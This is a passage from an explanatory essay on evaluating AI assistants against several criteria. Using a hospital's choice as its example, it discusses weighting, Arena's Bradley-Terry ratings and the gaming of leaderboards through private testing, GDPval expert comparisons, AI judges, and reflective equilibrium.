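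They report that Medium comes first under 66% of all possible weights, Small under 33% and Large under less than 1%. These shares are not a neutral measure of how much the weights matter, because they depend heavily on Large, which almost nobody would choose. With Large included and equal weights, Medium beats Small by 0.85 to 0.67. If Large's provider withdraws it, each scale runs only between Medium and Small, so Small gets 1 for energy and for cost, and Medium gets 1 only for time. Small then wins by 0.67 to 0.33 with equal weights, and comes first under 75% of all possible weights. Siraj and Barbati acknowledge that the meaning of a weight changes with the range of the scale. Fixing the ranges in advance would prevent the reversal.

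Even with fixed ranges, the share of possible weights that put a system first is not the probability that it is best, because every set of weights counts equally, whether or not anyone would defend it. In the hospital's case, C comes first under 81% of all possible weights, B under 17% and A under 2%. C does well largely because it leads on most of the listed attributes, and its share falls to 55% if the hospital leaves cost out.

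### Somebody still has to choose

A hospital given an efficient set of AI systems still has to choose one. Critics of partial rankings can therefore say that they only pass the weighting to the reader, who usually has less time and expertise than the evaluator. This criticism has some merit, because some readers given an unranked list will pick the first name on it, even if the list is in alphabetical order.

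But the reader has less to decide than the evaluator did. Once the hospital has ruled out A, it only has to decide whether B's 60 extra acceptable replies per 1,000 are worth one more serious error, an extra $40 and a language gap one percentage point wider. People can answer that without setting four weights. An evaluator can help readers by publishing this question alongside the list.

An unranked list, like a leaderboard with adjustable weights, serves whoever is choosing. In a hospital, that is the purchasing manager, but a serious error would injure a patient. The hospital can ask patients the question about B and C before it buys.

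If people still can't say which option is better, choosing either may be reasonable. Sen distinguishes optimising, which requires an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, which requires only that no other option is better. Maximising is possible with a partial ranking. Chang disagrees when the options are truly incomparable, because she thinks a choice between them can't be justified, but a hospital that needs an assistant will still have to pick one.

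A series of switches can leave the hospital worse off even if no single switch is to something worse. Suppose it starts with the faster version of Candid, switches to Gentle, and a year later switches to the original Candid, which is slower than the version it started with. Broome argues that someone who chooses Gentle over the faster Candid has also rejected every lesser version of Candid, and should stick to that unless they are willing to disown the earlier choice. On this view, the hospital should compare each new candidate with the assistants it has already given up, as well as with the one it is using.

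## Checking a computed score against people's overall judgements

The hospital could skip the value functions and weights and ask people which assistant is better overall. People who have used an assistant may notice faults missing from the list of attributes, such as long-winded replies. They may also react to things that shouldn't count, such as attractive formatting. Schools have to mark essays, so they have been comparing overall judgements with computed scores for longer than AI researchers have.

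### Two ways to mark an essay

Teachers can mark an essay holistically, by reading the whole essay and giving it one mark, or analytically, by scoring separate features such as spelling and structure and sometimes adding up the scores. Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*, tried both methods on essays by 1,365 German eighth-graders. One group of raters gave each essay an overall mark on a five-level scale, and another group checked each essay against 14 yes-or-no criteria.

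The overall mark was more reliable than a typical yes-or-no criterion, such as a question about punctuation. About 0.69 of the variation in the overall mark came from real differences between essays, and the rest came from disagreement between raters. For a typical single criterion, the figure was only 0.46. Adding up all 14 criteria raised it to 0.73, because some of the raters' errors cancelled out. A computed total can therefore be as reliable as an overall judgement even when most of its parts are less reliable.

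Raters can be consistent and still reward the wrong thing. Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, found that overall marks on essays from a test of English for foreign students had a correlation of about 0.9 with the number of words. The overall marks also had correlations of 0.72 to 0.90 with separate marks for features such as vocabulary and grammar, but these fell to between 0.24 and 0.55 once the researchers removed the effect of length. Better writers may write more in the time allowed, so this doesn't prove that raters were rewarding length itself. But an overall mark and a computed score can agree largely because both go up with length.

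### Turning votes into ratings

The best-known overall judgements of AI systems are the votes on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena). Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, A wins a vote with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the best estimate is that A is 60/40 = 1.5 times as strong. On the logarithmic scale used for chess ratings, this is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If B also wins 60% of its votes against a third system, C, then A is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as C. The model predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that plain win rates lack this advantage because they ignore how strong each opponent was.

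The rating model fails when a single strength score for each system can't explain the votes. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60% of the votes, all three get the same rating. Like other voting methods, the ratings also don't measure how strongly people prefer one system to another. With only A and B, A leads by 70 points even if 60% of patients slightly prefer its replies and the other 40% find them unbearable.

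Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These voters tended to favour the left-hand answer, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry calculation. For example, if the left-hand answer won 55% of votes between equally good models, being on the left would be worth 35 points, and the calculation would allow for that before rating either model.

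### What voters reward

Arena can adjust for style in a similar way, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces its open-source ranking code, includes a style-controlled leaderboard among its examples. The need for such a leaderboard became obvious in April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place and many users couldn't see why. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* notes that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality", which may explain the ranking. According to Surge AI, a data-labelling company, that version answered "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis.

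Surge AI also re-examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are worth little, so this is weak evidence about how often voters are wrong. An experiment by Singh and colleagues is more informative. They trained versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. As LMArena has pointed out, an AI model judged that test, so the result doesn't show how human voters would have reacted. Still, it suggests that a developer can train a model to match an audience's preferences without making it much better in general.

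Adjusting for style can remove real differences in quality. If longer answers win partly because they contain more useful facts, subtracting the effect of length also removes some of what made them better.

### Keeping the best of many tries

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes private testing, in which some companies tested many versions of a model anonymously and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

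To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped.

LMArena is right about the gap, but a company that can discard its unlucky scores benefits from noise. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

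The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena says these figures depend on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 51.6%. It also says the advantage fades as new votes arrive, which is correct for the part that comes from luck.

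Under the Arena policy, companies may still test several versions of a model privately, and Arena sends the results only to them. It marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes correct for a version that scored well by luck, but the scores of the discarded versions stay hidden. Willison, a blogger, complained that Arena's first reply didn't address this point and that hiding those scores deprives the public of a useful signal. Companies can also still use the tests to find the version that voters like most.

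### Experts comparing finished work

In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts, who should be harder to impress than passing visitors, compare whole pieces of work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and the result might be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document.

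For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because the models' work had recognisable traits, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Two experts agreed 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that the experts match a consensus view equally often and independently of each other, each must match it about 82% of the time. A majority of three such experts would match it 92% of the time. But adding experts helps only when their errors are independent. If most experts overrate attractive slides, a larger panel will show that bias more consistently.

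Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original results, where experts rated 47.6% of its work at least as good as the professional's. It stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. A buyer who can easily fix a slide but can't check a calculation might reasonably prefer GPT-5. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives a figure of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to Epoch AI, the public leaderboard reports separate figures for wins alone and for wins plus ties, so comparisons between models need to use the same one.

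### What a preference leaves out

A win rate counts a loss the same whether the work was slightly worse or disastrous. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, the experts rated about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, for example because the model gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons with professionals. If it lost all the rest, about 1.8% of its work was catastrophic. Nobody rated the professionals' worst work in the same way, so we can't tell whether people do better.

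The cost of such failures could easily exceed the savings. A professional's time cost $361 per task on average and GPT-5 cost less than a dollar, so using GPT-5's work unchecked would save about $360 a task. Those savings would disappear if the average catastrophe cost more than about $20,000. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes, but it does include the cost of checking. Having an expert do the task without the model costs only 1.18 times as much as having the expert review GPT-5's work and redo it when it isn't good enough.

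Serious errors can be too rare for a judge to see. The hospital's assistant A makes four per 1,000 replies, and assistant C makes one. Someone who reads 100 replies from each has a 67% chance of seeing no serious errors from A and a 90% chance of seeing none from C, so most readers would not notice that A makes them four times as often.

Expert graders also judge the work from the point of view of whoever ordered it. A grader comparing two replies to a patient can't see that other patients are waiting longer on the phone. The tasks are also unusually clear and supply all the background. GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were cut to an average of 42% of their original length, because it struggled to work out what was missing.

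### AI models as judges

Because expert comparisons are slow and expensive, OpenAI also trained a model to make them. The model's judgements matched those of human experts 66% of the time, while the experts matched each other 71% of the time. On the assumptions above, the model would match the consensus about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for a single expert. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

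A judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank systems well, because many of its errors cancel out over hundreds of questions. Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard, which an AI model marks, has a correlation of 98.6% with Chatbot Arena. The errors that remain are the ones the judge makes consistently, such as favouring a particular style. Desai and colleagues found in 2026 that benchmarks marked by a language model stood apart from all the others, which is a reason to be wary of these consistent errors. An evaluator who uses an AI judge for every attribute may partly be measuring that judge's biases each time.

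AI judges are easier to trust on narrow questions. In October 2026, Arena began using one to decide whether a failed computer command was the fault of the AI agent that ran it. Its previous rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures, and had missed real errors that later parts of a command concealed. The update shifted many models' scores, but Arena changed the scoring formula at the same time, so the judge may account for only part of the shift. People can check such a judge by reading the commands, which is much easier than checking a judge that only reports which of two answers is better.

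### Judgement against formulas

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with formulas for decades, and the formulas usually do at least as well. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl define the "clinical" method as informal thought, sometimes with discussion, and the "mechanical" method as a fixed procedure such as an equation. Meehl had made the comparison famous with a 1954 book, when only a few studies existed. According to a later passage that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the studies since then have overwhelmingly come out the same way.

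*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of predictions about health and behaviour. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. Dawes found that even formulas that weight every factor equally can work well.

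These researchers, like Dawes, had a later outcome to check the predictions against. Overall performance has no such outcome, so this evidence doesn't show that a computed score is a better guide to it than people's judgement. The hospital can rely on the evidence when predicting something it can observe, such as how many emergencies an assistant will miss, but not when deciding how many missed emergencies would outweigh a saving of $10,000.

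Even when the true outcome is known, it may be unclear whether a formula or human judgement is better. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that formulas for diagnosing disease were rarely superior to doctors' judgement. Usually one method missed fewer cases while the other correctly ruled out the disease in more people. Choosing between them requires deciding how much each kind of error matters, which is the same problem as weighting the parts of an overall score.

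A formula also doesn't account for facts left out of it. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule the formula. People's overall judgements are most useful for finding cases like this.

### Using each to check the other

The hospital can ask people to compare the assistants before they see the computed scores, so that the scores can't influence them. It can then look for pairs that the two methods rank differently, starting with those where both results are clear, because a narrow disagreement may be chance. Each conflict has several possible causes:

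| Possible cause | How to check | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A result is missing or wrong | Go back to the data | The data |
| The list lacks an attribute | Ask people for their reasons | The list of attributes |
| A weight is wrong | Show people the trade-off it implies | The weight |
| Something irrelevant swayed people | Remove it and ask again | How much their votes count |

Missing results are worth ruling out first because they are easy to find. Harman and Scheuerman, in *Multi-Criteria Model Comparison for Large Language Models*, used the Borda count to combine HELM's results for 67 models in eight categories. Llama 2 came first for accuracy, fairness and robustness but only seventh overall, because it had no results for calibration, efficiency or summarization and the method still ranked it in each. In the five categories where it had results, Llama 2 scored 297 points, seven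 fewer than the overall winner, a Cohere model, and more than any of the other five models that finished above it.

The other causes are harder to tell apart. Suppose the hospital scores the assistants with the patients' weights, which put B ahead of A by 0.57 to 0.45. It then shows patients pairs of replies without naming the assistants, and they prefer A's in 64% of the comparisons. One explanation is that they judge single replies and almost never see a serious error. The hospital can tell them that A makes four serious errors per 1,000 replies and B makes two. If they then switch to B, the hospital was right to count a difference they couldn't see in the comparisons. If they understand the figures and still prefer A, the weight on errors may be too high.

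The patients might also say that A's replies sound kinder, a quality that isn't on the list. Or they might prefer A's replies because they are longer. To test this, the hospital can cut A's replies to the length of B's without removing any information. If the preference for A falls from 64% to 50%, the extra words explain the preference.

This experiment can't determine whether the preference is a mistake. Some patients, told that the extra sentences contain no new information, may be embarrassed to have preferred them. The hospital should discount their votes, because the length distracted them. Others may say that a short reply to a frightening question feels cold. In that case the score is missing an attribute, reassurance, which the hospital should measure.

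### Whether this is circular

This procedure can look like cheating. If the hospital changes the score whenever it differs from people's judgements, and discounts those judgements whenever they differ from the score, the two will eventually match regardless of how good the assistants are. This is especially easy with only three assistants, since a suitable choice of weights can put any of them first.

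Philosophers have defended a similar back-and-forth, called reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that we justify rules of reasoning by adjusting them to the inferences we accept, while giving up inferences that break rules we are unwilling to change. John Rawls named the method and applied it to justice. He started from "considered judgements", those people make calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake. On this view, both the rules and the judgements can be revised, and both gain support from fitting together.

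So it matters a lot how good the reasons for each change are. Until September 2026, Arena measured how well an agent took correction by whether it fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out. The newest models needed fewer corrections, but a model got no credit for being right the first time. Arena now judges every turn of the conversation that it can. Users are better off when they don't have to correct an assistant at all, which is a good reason for the change whichever models benefit, though a sceptic might say that Arena made it because the best-known models weren't scoring highly enough.

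Critics of reflective equilibrium object that a consistent set of prejudices would pass the test. If everyone at the hospital assumes that patients who speak little English can wait longer, the weights and the overall judgements may agree perfectly. Outside evidence, such as records of how often delays harmed those patients, can help, and so can asking the patients themselves.

To avoid fitting the score only to the answers it already has, the hospital can also set aside some comparisons, adjust the score using the rest, and then check whether the new score predicts people's choices in the comparisons it set aside. If it predicts them no better than the old score did, the changes probably only accounted for particular disagreements. Good predictions would show that the score reflects what these people value, though others may value something else. Managers who start with the budget and patients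 who start with their own safety could each reach stable weights and still want different assistants.
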